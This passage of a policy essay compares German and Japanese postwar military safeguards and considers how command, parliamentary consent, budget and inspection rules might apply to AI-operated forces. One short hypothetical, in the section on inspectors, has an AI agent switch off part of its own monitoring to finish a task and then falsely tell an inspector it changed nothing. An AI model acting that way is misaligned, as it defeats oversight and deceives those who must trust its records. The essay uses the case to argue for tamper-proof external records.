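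Schnez had sent his proposals to the minister, as a general should, and was not threatening to disobey. His worry that an army could become too comfortable to fight was also legitimate. But he wanted society to adapt to the army, the reverse of Baudissin's idea. Helmut Schmidt, who had become defence minister that October, left Schnez in his post until 1971. The service regulation of 1972 confirmed the doctrine Schnez had wanted to revise. By then Baudissin had retired without ever leading the school that taught his ideas.

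### What soldiers know and believe

In 2013, the Bundeswehr's researchers surveyed more than 7,000 soldiers about Innere Führung and found that officers knew the doctrine much better than the lowest ranks did. A private can experience decent leadership without knowing its official name, but he may not know when he is entitled to refuse an order.

The defence commissioner's figure of 0.4 per cent of soldiers with consistently far-right views comes from a 2022 survey of about 4,300 soldiers and civilian employees. The estimate is rough because it rests on fewer than twenty respondents. In a force of more than 180,000 it would mean some 700 people, many of them with access to weapons. In a 2007 survey of about 2,300 students at the Bundeswehr's two universities, mostly future officers, 13 per cent supported aims of the New Right, an intellectual current of the far right. The two surveys measured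 different things, so the lower figure in 2022 does not show that extremism has declined.

Individual cases suggest that much depends on the people around a soldier. French instructors rejected the master's thesis of a German exchange officer, Franco A., as racist. His German superiors accepted his excuses and let him write another. He later posed as a Syrian refugee while serving as a first lieutenant, and in 2022 a Frankfurt court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison for planning an attack.

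In 2020 police found explosives and ammunition buried in the garden of a sergeant major in the KSK, the German army's special forces. A captain in the unit then wrote about a culture in which soldiers tolerated extremists and feared speaking up. The letter went to the defence minister, who dissolved one of the KSK's companies. The KSK's commander had let soldiers return missing ammunition anonymously, without questions. The captain did what section 8 of the Soldiers Act requires, but by then extremists had been in the unit for years.

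Disciplinary courts have also dealt with soldiers who kept quiet. In a case decided in 2023 (reproduced in Omnilex, 2023), the charges against a soldier included failing to report people in a battalion who were hoarding ammunition for a civil war, and saying that he would die weapon in hand if the government continued its integration policy. In December 2022 police arrested former officers and a serving KSK soldier over a plot to overthrow the government, and their trials began in 2024. The investigations at Zweibrücken followed in 2025.

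In 2023 the Bundestag responded by making dismissal easier. The ministry must now dismiss a career soldier who seriously pursues aims hostile to the democratic order, and it no longer has to go through a disciplinary court to do so. Groh (2023), a law professor at the Bundeswehr's Munich university, examined the bill for the deputies. The rule helps against extremists once someone has identified them, but it does not address comrades who fail to report them.

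### The Self-Defense Forces: obedience and a code of ethics

Japanese law has no equivalent of section 11. Article 57 of the Self-Defense Forces Act requires members to follow their superiors' official orders faithfully and lists no exceptions. During a defence operation, a member who disobeys faces up to seven years in prison. Japanese lawyers generally hold that an official order is void if it is gravely and obviously illegal, but a soldier would not learn this from reading the article.

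The Defense Agency issued its own ethical code, the "Attitude of SDF Personnel", in June 1961. It covers awareness of the mission, personal development, responsibility, discipline and solidarity. It resembles Innere Führung in requiring members to stay out of politics and remain close to the people, but differs on obedience. Under the code, superiors should give appropriate orders, and members should develop a habit of active obedience based on their own understanding. Baudissin would have agreed that obedience should be based on understanding, but the code gives no guidance for members whose understanding leads them to conclude that they should not obey.

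After the security laws of 2015 allowed Japan to fight to defend another country, a Ground SDF member asked the courts to declare in advance that he would not have to obey an order to do so, arguing that the laws were unconstitutional. In 2019 the Supreme Court overturned a decision to let his case proceed, and the lower court then dismissed it without deciding whether the laws were constitutional. Pfaff had won after first refusing an order, but a Japanese soldier could do the same only by risking prison.

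The founders of the SDF had good reason to stress obedience, because imperial officers had repeatedly disobeyed the government in the name of a higher loyalty, whereas their West German counterparts were thinking of soldiers who had obeyed too much.

### Who refuses, and does it help?

Innere Führung works as a safeguard only if an order has to pass through many separate people, any of whom might recognise that it is wrong, fear guilt or punishment, and refuse. If each of *n* people independently objects with probability *q*, the chance that nobody objects is

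(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each of fifty people independently has a one-in-twenty chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 8 per cent, so there would usually be at least one objection. But soldiers' decisions are not independent, because they have the same training and superiors and watch what their comrades do.

In July 1942, Reserve Police Battalion 101 received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów in Poland. Its commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to take part. The historian Christopher Browning found that about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. More dropped out during the shooting, but the others killed about 1,500 people. The refusals kept some men from becoming murderers but did not save the victims, because enough men remained to carry out the orders.

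Fear of punishment explains less of German soldiers' obedience to criminal orders than defendants later claimed. Historians and prosecutors have found no proven case of a German executed for refusing to shoot civilians. The Wehrmacht's penal code already made a soldier liable if he knowingly carried out a criminal order, but almost nobody enforced that provision. Military courts did have around 20,000 soldiers executed, mostly for desertion or undermining morale. Soldiers could see which offences the state punished. The rule in section 11 of the Soldiers Act therefore needs prosecutors and judges who will apply it, and probably comrades who would not treat a soldier who refuses as a traitor.

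Refusing orders can stop an armed revolt if enough people do it. On 29 February 1936 the army command in Tokyo dropped leaflets and broadcast appeals telling the rebels' soldiers to return to barracks. Most did, and the revolt collapsed. They left because they learned that the emperor wanted them to, so they were obeying a different authority more than acting on conscience. In Berlin on 20 July 1944, Major Otto Ernst Remer also refused his superiors' orders when he stopped obeying the plotters after speaking to Hitler by telephone. His troops then helped crush the coup.

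Refusal does not always favour civilian control. Some of the generals who would not defend the government against the Kapp Putsch may have had sincere scruples about firing on other German soldiers. Section 11 would not excuse them today, since defending the government is neither a crime nor a violation of dignity, and section 8 requires it. Whether the Pfaff ruling would excuse them is less clear, because it protects a sincere conviction whatever its content, but a court would probably hold that soldiers cannot raise such an objection in the middle of a coup.

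By refusing, Pfaff avoided taking part in something he believed was wrong, which is the freedom Article 4 protects. His refusal did not stop the software project or Germany's support for the war. A refusal can restrain a government only if it reaches somebody with the power to act on it, as the KSK captain's letter did, or comes from people whom the government cannot replace. The fewer people an order has to pass through, because crews are smaller or AI systems do their work, the less likely either kind of resistance becomes.

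## Did the constitutions or antimilitarist culture restrain the two countries?

Since 1945 neither country's armed forces have seized power or started a war, and Japan's SDF has apparently never killed anyone in combat. The rules on command, consent and conscience may explain this, but both countries had also lost a catastrophic war and have had American protection for most of the time since, so they might have acted much the same under weaker constitutions.

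### Three explanations

The political scientist Thomas Berger argues in *Cultures of Antimilitarism* (1998) that defeat changed what Germans and Japanese, including politicians, would accept from an army, and that the disputes over rearmament in the 1950s made these new attitudes habitual. Peter Katzenstein makes a similar case about Japan in *Cultural Norms and National Security* (1996), but he counts legal norms among the influences on policy. If culture was the cause, restraint should last for some time after the law is loosened or a new threat appears, and fade only as people's beliefs change.

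If the legal rules restrained the two countries, policy should change little while the text stays the same, and governments should use any new legal freedom fairly soon after getting it.

In a 2004 article, "Pacifism or Passing the Buck?", Jennifer Lind attributed Japan's restraint mostly to its alliance with the United States. A state with a strong ally can leave expensive and dangerous military work to that ally, even if it is not pacifist. Theorists call this buck-passing. Lind pointed out that Japan had become one of the world's foremost military powers despite its supposed antimilitarism. Her account predicts that Japan will do more when threats grow or American help looks less certain, whatever its voters think. Green, in *Strategies vs. Norms*, compared the two explanations and also preferred the strategic one. A 2004 post on the blog Muninn, *Testing Theories of Japanese Security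 Policy*, repeated the criticism that Lind had oversimplified her opponents' position, since scholars who study norms do not claim that only ideas matter.

### Restraint is not obedience

Restraint and obedience can occur separately, though writers on postwar Japan and Germany often merge them. Restraint is a government's reluctance to use force abroad, and obedience is the military's willingness to do what civilians have lawfully decided. Britain and the United States have obedient forces and have fought many wars, while Brazil's army took power in 1964 and ruled for two decades without attacking a neighbour.

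Berger and Lind were mainly explaining restraint rather than the military's obedience. American protection does not explain obedience well, because Greece and Turkey also had it and still had coups. Public dislike of the military does not seem to be enough either. In the 1920s the Japanese army was so unpopular that some officers avoided wearing uniform in the street, and in 1925 the government abolished four divisions. Six years later the Kwantung Army seized Manchuria. In Germany, huge crowds demonstrated under the slogan "No more war" in the early 1920s, while Seeckt was building the Black Reichswehr.

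Antimilitarism was broader after 1945 than in the 1920s and included many conservatives, so the two periods are not exactly comparable. Still, ministers had also gained the power to replace generals and stay in office afterward, as von Hassel did in 1966 and Kanemaru in 1978. The rules on command probably do more to make generals obey than to restrain the two countries, provided ministers are willing to use them.

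Antimilitarist opinion can even make officers less honest with their ministers. The Ground Staff Office might have sent the South Sudan logs to the minister without hesitation if the Japanese public had been less anxious about the word "combat".

### When the text and the policy diverged

Article 9 has not changed since 1947, but Japan has gone from having no armed forces to planning strikes on bases in another country, so the text alone did not determine the policy. The main changes tended to follow outside shocks, such as the Korean War, the Gulf War of 1991, the North Korean missile that flew over Japan in 1998 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This pattern fits Lind's argument better than Berger's.

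Article 9 still affected which weapons a government could buy without controversy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, missile defence met very little opposition in Japan because it seemed to suit the article's defensive purpose. Japanese planners began to want more firepower after the confrontation with China over the Senkaku Islands in 2010–2012.

Germany's frequent amendments to the Basic Law are weak evidence about its culture, because they need no referendum. The Constitutional Court's 1994 ruling, which allowed military missions abroad, is a better test. Within five years German aircraft were taking part in NATO's air war over Kosovo, roughly as one would expect if the law had been holding governments back. But Germany then stayed out of the wars in Iraq and Libya, although the ruling did not require it to.

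Iraq is the hardest case for the view that the constitutions' text restrained the two countries. Japan, with the stricter constitution, sent about 600 soldiers to Samawah in 2004, while Germany sent none. The most likely reason is that Japan wanted to please the United States, whose help it needed against North Korea, whereas Germany no longer had a hostile army on its border. But the Japanese troops repaired roads and supplied water while Dutch and later British and Australian soldiers guarded the area. Japan's laws and voters probably explain why its troops did so little military work. Lind could answer that a buck-passing state would also send a token force.

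An older case separates the explanations better, because the Americans were encouraging Japan to do more. In 1952 Prime Minister Yoshida and his ally Ogata Taketora were planning a central intelligence agency. *Explaining the Absence of a Japanese Central Intelligence Agency* (Williams, 2013) finds that American intelligence officers supplied the CIA as a model, and finds little sign that Washington tried to block the plan. Japan ended up with a research office of thirty people. In April 1956, by contrast, West Germany took over an American-financed organisation led by former Wehrmacht officers and made it the country's foreign intelligence service.

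Article 9 does not mention spying, so the ban on armed forces cannot explain Japan's decision either. Williams thinks the plan failed mainly because of attacks on its leading supporters. Some of the attackers were protecting their own organisations, but they succeeded because many politicians and journalists feared for civil liberties the Japanese had only just gained. This is good evidence that antimilitarism mattered in Japan. It fits Berger's account less well, because he described a similar culture in West Germany, where the agency went ahead.

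### The build-ups after 2022

Both countries began large military build-ups within a year of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Germany created a special fund of 100 billion euros and amended the Basic Law to allow the borrowing. Japan did not amend its constitution. *Japan Steps Up* (Lind 2022) describes its plan to double military spending, adding about $315 billion over five years. Lind wrote *The End of Japanese Buck-Passing* the following year.

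The timing suggests that fear of Russia, China and North Korea mattered more than either constitution. Whether it vindicates Lind is less clear. If low spending shows that a country is passing the buck and high spending shows that it has stopped, her theory fits almost any outcome, unless someone specifies in advance how large a threat must be to make a country spend more. Berger's argument has the same problem, because its supporters can describe any new weapon as defensive and conclude that the antimilitarist culture is intact.

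In any case, buying weapons is not the same as using them. The surveys are more useful here because they cover both.

### What voters accept

The Star's *74% of Japanese want stronger defence* (2026) reports a survey by the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper and the Japan Institute of International Affairs, which 2,085 of 3,000 eligible voters answered. Seventy-four per cent supported strengthening Japan's defence capabilities and 24 per cent opposed it. Fewer, 58 per cent, supported spending more on defence, and only 7 per cent chose higher taxes as the main way to pay for it. Seventy-nine per cent thought the alliance with the United States deterred attacks on Japan.

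Goroku, Iida and colleagues (2026), in *UTokyo ROLES Survey*, questioned 2,146 people online in February 2026, matched to the census by sex, age and region. Supporters of higher defence spending outnumbered opponents two to one, yet more than 45 per cent agreed that force should not be used under any circumstances. When asked to pick up to three imminent threats to Japan's security, 37.8 per cent chose being dragged into other countries' wars, slightly more than the 34.7 per cent who chose an attack on Japan. About half saw the United States itself as a threat.

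The law and public opinion now differ most over Taiwan. The 2015 laws let Japan fight beside American forces if its own survival is at stake, and in November 2025 Takaichi told the Diet that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could meet that condition. Caixin's *民调：83%日本民意反对自卫队武装介入台海 三成拒美军使用基地作战* (2026) reports a Japan Press Research Institute survey from July and August 2026. Only 9.9 per cent wanted the SDF to fight alongside American forces in a conflict over Taiwan, down from 13.3 per cent in 2023, and more than 83 per cent leaned against any military intervention. The looser law has not made the public more willing to fight, though people may answer differently once missiles are falling near Okinawa.

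German survey results look similar, though the questions differ. In a 2023 survey of about 2,200 people by the Bundeswehr's research centre, 57 per cent wanted higher defence spending. The same year, the Körber Foundation asked about 1,000 Germans whether their country should become more involved in international crises or remain restrained. Fifty-four per cent chose restraint and 38 per cent chose more involvement. Seventy-one per cent rejected a leading military role for Germany in Europe. By then, missions abroad had been lawful for almost thirty years, and the war in Ukraine was in its second year.

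These results favour Berger's explanation over a purely legal one, at least for voters. They do not rule out Lind's explanation, because people may say their own country should not fight when they expect the Americans to do so. Most of Goroku and colleagues' respondents did expect the United States to intervene if China, Russia or North Korea attacked Japan.

### Why back the build-up but not the amendment?

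According to Sakaiya, Japanese voters broadly support the build-up but, paradoxically, do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending. Using the March–April 2026 round of the UTokyo-Asahi Survey, he argues that supporting Takaichi does not mean supporting revision. The survey, which the political scientist Taniguchi Masaki runs with the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper, has covered both voters and politicians since 2003 and asks them many of the same questions, so researchers can compare the two groups directly.

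Politicians are much keener on revising the constitution than voters. Before the February 2026 election, 98 per cent of LDP candidates told the *Yomiuri* that they favoured revision, according to Financial News (2026). The Standard's *More than 80pc in Japan back enshrining Self Defense Forces in constitution* reports 81.1 per cent in favour, but the respondents were almost certainly the new members of the House of Representatives rather than the public. The poll went to 465 people three days after the election, and the House has exactly 465 seats.

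Japanese voters' support for amending Article 9 depends heavily on how the question is worded. In spring 2025 the *Yomiuri* asked 2,012 voters about each paragraph of the article separately, Asia Business Daily reports. Eighty per cent saw no need to change the first, which renounces war, but they split 47 to 49 over changing the second, which bans armed forces. CEIAS's *Is Japan Giving Up on Pacifism* analyses a 2022 survey of 1,220 people, in which one question covered the whole article: "Do you think Japan should amend Article 9 of the Constitution?" Thirty-three per cent said yes, 20 per cent said no, and 43 per cent had no opinion. With so many undecided, a poll's wording can easily produce a majority either way.

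The paradox may also be shrinking. In a face-to-face survey by the news agency Jiji Press in May 2026, 42.2 per cent wanted to amend Article 9 and 38.6 per cent wanted to leave it unchanged, according to Adnkronos' *Majority in Japan Backs Constitutional Amendments*. Opponents had been ahead in the previous survey. Two-thirds of those who wanted an amendment said the constitution should state clearly that Japan may defend itself, which has been the government's position since 1954. Opponents outnumbered supporters among people aged 70 or over, but also among people in their thirties, so memories of the war and its aftermath do not fully explain the opposition.

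The rest of the paradox is easier to understand if voters see Article 9 as a limit on the cabinet. Someone can want more missiles to deter China and still not want a prime minister to have more freedom to use them. The political scientist Paul Midford argued in *Rethinking Japanese Public Opinion and Security* (2011) that the Japanese accept defending their own territory but do not trust their state with anything more. Consistent with this view, 64 per cent of respondents to a Kyodo News poll in April 2026 opposed revising the constitution to send the SDF to the Strait of Hormuz, according to Unseen Japan's *64% Say No to Constitutional Revision for SDF Hormuz Deployment*.

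Governments have also removed the most obvious reason to amend Article 9 by reinterpreting it whenever they wanted a new capability. Voters who want a stronger SDF don't need an amendment to get one. The Asahi Shimbun's *Survey* found that constitutional reform ranks well below the cost of living among voters' concerns, so votes for Takaichi in February were often about other issues.

### Separating law from culture

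Law and culture almost certainly strengthened each other. The liberties that Japanese politicians and journalists defended against an intelligence agency in the 1950s came largely from the 1947 constitution. For decades the opposition quoted Article 9 at ministers, who had to answer because voters cared. Financial News' *Japan Accelerates Toward a 'Country Able to Wage War'* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of 1,827 voters told the *Asahi* in April 2026 that the constitution's pacifist premise was being shaken. Many people evidently still judge defence policy by the constitution's text, even though the policy no longer matches it.

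Comparing Japan with West Germany cannot show how much each factor contributed to their restraint, because both were defeated, adopted new constitutions and had an American security guarantee. Adding Italy to the comparison helps a little. It also lost the war and joined NATO, and its constitution rejects war as a means of settling international disputes, in words close to the first paragraph of Article 9. But it bombed Iraqi targets in 1991 and Libyan ones in 2011, and sent about 3,000 soldiers to Iraq in 2003. A renunciation of war and an American ally were therefore not enough to produce restraint like Japan's. However, Italy never banned armed forces and had changed sides in 1943, so either the law or the memory of the war could explain the difference.

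Rules that exist only as policy also help separate the effects of law from those of culture. Japan's three non-nuclear principles, under which it will not make, possess or admit nuclear weapons, date from 1967 and are in neither the constitution nor a statute. In August 2026, 76 per cent of the public still supported them, according to Japan Today's *76% in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles*. It is difficult to credit the law for a commitment that has lasted almost sixty years without legal force. The commitment may still depend on the alliance. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, found that most members of Japan's strategic elite opposed acquiring nuclear weapons, but that their views could shift if South Korea built a bomb or the United States reduced its forces in the region.

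An American withdrawal would therefore test Lind's explanation better than any survey, and a successful referendum to amend Article 9 would come closest to testing the effect of the text. If Japan amended the article and continued to use force as rarely as before, the wording probably mattered less than its defenders think. But the referendum would not isolate the effect of the text, because the voters who approved the amendment might already have changed their minds about war. Historians could learn more from cabinet papers on decisions not to act, such as Germany's on Libya, if the papers record whether ministers rejected an option because it was unlawful, because voters would punish them, or because they expected the Americans to act anyway.

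## Applying the rules on command, consent and inspection to AI-operated forces

Many of the postwar safeguards govern which officials give orders, who must agree first, and who may see the files. They do not specify how a force fights, so most would already cover an AI-operated force as written. But in practice each relied on something that AI could change, such as how fast a state can recruit soldiers or how many people can write a war plan. Few published proposals deal with these safeguards directly. The equivalents suggested here are inferences from the German and Japanese cases, except where a named source proposes them.

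### What governments require now

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before units receive them.

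The directive is less restrictive than it sounds. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also excludes cyber weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review. A later Breaking Defense article (2023) quotes a spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

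In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

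Congress has begun to write its own rules. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must now tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives the directive, and explain why. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a proposal to write human authority over lethal force into the annual defence bill.

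Germany does not seem to have published an equivalent of the directive. In 2022 it joined France and five other European countries in proposing that states outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and that they regulate other autonomous weapons. Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that work without human involvement. Its defence ministry issued guidelines in 2025 that sort AI projects by risk and put the riskier ones through legal and technical reviews. The guidelines cover the development of equipment but not how commanders use it.

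### Command authority

Article 65a of the Basic Law works because the minister's orders pass through people who know whose orders they are. What an AI system does also depends on the instructions its developers wrote, the limits its operators set, and later updates. Anyone who can change these has a share of command, even if the law gives command to the minister alone. In 1966 Helmut Schmidt complained that 60 officials in one department could send messages to every company in the Bundeswehr. The comparable number in an AI-operated force is the number of people with access rights to change its instructions.

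An equivalent of Article 65a would give the minister authority over the AI system's settings as well as over orders. Weimar's constitution required a second signature on the president's military orders, and a similar rule could require two named people to approve any important change to the system.

The American memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects civilian command, since a supplier able to shut down such a system would hold power over the forces outside the cabinet's control. It also removes a possible check on how the government uses AI. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive measures in early 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop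 safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance at home. If suppliers may no longer set such limits, Congress will have to, and it is better suited to the task because it is elected.

### Consent before deployment

Germany's Participation Act requires a parliamentary mandate when soldiers are, or are likely to be, involved in armed operations. A government could argue that drones flown from a base in Germany involve no soldiers in the Act's sense. It would probably lose, because the Constitutional Court requires parliament's consent for any armed deployment and reviews such claims fully, as it did over the AWACS flights in 2008.

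A bigger problem is that the mandate caps the number of soldiers. The government must also state their capabilities, but a cap of 50 soldiers would do little to limit a force that could send out 5,000 drones. An equivalent mandate for AI-operated forces would also cap the number and type of weapons and list the kinds of target the system may attack. It would lapse if the ministry replaced the software with something substantially different.

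Bundestag deputies might care less about missions that risk only machines, and better wording of the consent rules cannot restore their caution. Governments have had to justify missions carefully partly because German soldiers could die on them. Without that risk, a mission is easier to approve and to extend.

### Strength in the budget

Article 87a requires the budget to show how many soldiers the forces have. The figure was informative because soldiers take months to train and are hard to hide. If *s* soldiers each supervise *k* drones, the force can use

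*s* × *k*

drones at once. The budget fixes *s*, but a software update can raise *k* overnight.

A budget could list drones, explosives and computing centres, which take time and money to build, along with the highest *k* that the minister allows. Counting copies of the software would be pointless, since copying costs almost nothing. A ministry could still evade this control by buying unarmed drones for a civilian agency and converting them later, much as the army listed the men of the Black Reichswehr as labourers.

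Planning software is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra oversight for systems that meet two tests. The system must both depend on machine learning that brings particular risks, such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings, and contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force. The second test applies even when a human makes the final decision, so it covers planning aids that the American directive's definition leaves out. Either proposal would give deputies a list of what to ask for, though neither is about budgets.

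### An inspector with access to the files

Germany's defence commissioner learns most from soldiers' letters. A force with few soldiers would produce few letters, so its inspector would depend on records instead. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes a continuous archive of what a system did, the sequence of its decisions, and what its operators entered. This archive would be far more complete than the daily logs that Japan's Ground SDF hid after the fighting in South Sudan.

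But a complete record can still be unreliable if the system it describes can interfere with it. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, has orders to remove whatever is slowing its planning. It takes this as permission to switch off part of its own monitoring. When an inspector later asks about the gap, it wrongly answers that it changed nothing.

An AI agent's records could still be unreliable in such a case, even though it has no career to protect. The Ground Staff Office had a motive for hiding its logs, but an agent that switches off a monitor because it is too focused on finishing a task leaves the same gap in the record without any motive to hide something. The agent's own account of what happened is also no better evidence than an officer's.

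Machine-kept records therefore solve the problem only if the system cannot alter them. A separate recorder could send copies to the ministry and to parliament's inspector at the same time. Several copies would be better than one. The Ground SDF's logs survived because so many people had saved them. In Germany, the minister or his permanent deputy must already decide personally whether to withhold a file from the commissioner. The law could require the same personal decision, with a report to the Defence Committee, before anyone reduces what is recorded.

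An inspector would also need help to interpret the archive. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the models are partly opaque, so investigators may be unable to establish why a system chose a target even when they have every entry. The United States has not moved toward outside inspection. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess a memorandum that makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI.

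### One model planning for every service

West Germany did without an independent general staff because the old one had both written the war plans and advised on using them. An AI system could end up in the same position without seeking it. If the army, navy and air force all plan with the same model, and the minister's office uses it to summarise their plans, the model will have written the proposal, the alternatives and the advice to the minister.

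Suppose a planner overlooks a serious flaw with probability *e*, and a checker overlooks it with probability *c*. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook it is

*e* × *c*.

If the planner and the checker each have a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a flaw, and their errors are independent, the chance that both overlook it is 1 per cent. If the checker is a copy of the planner, it will tend to overlook the same flaws, so the chance stays close to 10 per cent.

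Human reviewers do not automatically provide that independence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains that decision-support systems can generate and rank courses of action. It warns that people may trust the system too readily and that its framing of the options may distort their judgment. Furuya had much the same concern about the options that officers gave Japanese ministers.

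The equivalent of having no general staff would be a second planning model from another supplier, in an office that answers to the minister and not to the Inspector General. The two models would sometimes disagree and cause delay, but a minister who hears about the disagreement can choose between their plans. The American memorandum requires agencies to buy AI from several suppliers to avoid depending on one company, and this policy would also make second opinions easier to get.

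In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would put the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating the command requires a law. The memo's plan, if Congress does not pass one in time, is for the defense secretary to delegate his existing powers. Civilians would still be in charge, but Congress would have less say in the command's design than the law intends.

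### Dependence on allies

West Germany could hardly have fought a war alone, because allied headquarters held the plans and American soldiers guarded the nuclear warheads. AI weakens the first restraint, because a country that once needed hundreds of allied staff officers to run a campaign might use software instead, without any foreign officer seeing the plan.

It could instead become dependent on a foreign AI supplier, but that would restrain it differently. NATO's officers sat in the same headquarters as the Germans and answered to several governments, whereas a supplier answers to its owners and its own government. The supplier may also be able to switch off the system during a justified defence as easily as during an unlawful attack. Governments will want to escape such dependence, and Washington is already trying to.

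The American warheads suggest a better model, in which two countries must both act before a weapon can be used. Allies could require joint authorisation for the most dangerous AI-operated units. Allies may not currently know where such weapons are. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the United States briefs its allies on autonomous weapons stationed in or passing through their territory.

### A ban and the lesson of Article 9

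Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument. By September 2026 more than 70 states regarded the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report that month, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) questions whether the states agree on which weapons the report describes.

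Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador suggested finishing in 2028 instead. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

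The treaty's members settled for less at their November review conference, agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from the United States and Israel as well.

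If a ban does follow, governments under pressure would probably reinterpret it, as Japan did with Article 9. Japan kept the words "war potential" but decided that they meant anything above the minimum needed for self-defence. A government facing a ban on weapons "outside human control" could similarly argue that a colonel who approved a target list in the morning was still in control of the strikes that evening. Almost every weapon would pass that test, because a person activates it at some point.

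A ban would last longer if it set limits that outsiders can measure, such as how many hours may pass between a human decision and an attack, and how far a weapon may travel in that time. It would also need someone to interpret it whom the government does not appoint, which Article 9 lacked in practice. Compliance would still be hard to verify, since the same drone can wait for a human decision on one software setting and attack without one on another.

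Article 9 was still worth having because it kept some weapons out of Japan for decades and forced ministers to justify each new one to the Diet. A vaguely worded ban on autonomous weapons could have the same effect in countries where parliament and the press question ministers, but probably not in Russia.

### A drone brigade under the German procedure

Suppose the German defence ministry wants to send a new brigade of 400 soldiers and 20,000 armed drones to guard a ceasefire line outside Europe. An AI system designed the brigade, wrote its operating plan and will propose its targets.

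| Step | Human check | When it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Ministry staff review the plan and the minister approves it | Nobody can rework the plan without the system that wrote it |
| Legal review | Lawyers check whether the new weapon complies with international law | Engineers change the software afterwards and nobody repeats the review |
| Purchase | The Budget Committee approves contracts above 25 million euros | Later updates cost less than that and never reach the committee |
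| Strength | The Bundestag passes a budget showing the number of soldiers | The budget shows 400 soldiers, whatever the drones can do |
| Mandate | The Bundestag votes on the mission | The risk estimates all come from the planning system |
| Operation | Officers approve each target | Targets arrive faster than officers can check them |
| Inquiry | The Defence Committee questions witnesses and reads files | The officers followed the system's advice and the files do not explain it |

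The legal review needs particular care in this case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system tested only in temperate Europe may perform badly elsewhere, even if its training covered other climates. Lawyers who approved the drones after trials in Lower Saxony would know little about how the drones behave in a desert.

Target approval stops being a check when officers have too little time to examine each target. If the system proposes 600 targets an hour and twenty officers share the work, each officer has two minutes per target. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the brigade needs a hundred officers, or a system that proposes no more than 120 targets an hour. Otherwise, most approvals would be guesses, and the officers would be responsible for decisions they had not really made. Deputies could write the limit of 120 targets an hour into the mandate if the government agreed to propose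 it.

The Bundestag's vote would still be a real decision, because deputies can refuse a mission without understanding the software. If something goes wrong, a quarter of the Defence Committee can force an inquiry. Deputies have the least influence over design, because by the time they vote, the ministry has bought the drones and promised them to its allies. The frigate *Hessen* was also already at sea when the Bundestag debated its mission, but deputies knew what a frigate could do, and they may not know this about AI-operated drones.

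### Is there time to ask?

One objection is that AI-operated forces will fight too fast for anyone to consent first. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But a government could treat that speed as a reason to drop the human check, since a force that waits for approval may lose to one that does not.

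The objection is mostly wrong about parliamentary votes, because the Bundestag consents to missions, not to individual shots. The *Hessen* did not need further approval before it opened fire. A surprise attack is a harder case, but German law already lets the government respond immediately and seek approval afterwards. The American directive also makes some allowance for speed by exempting from its senior review certain human-supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships.

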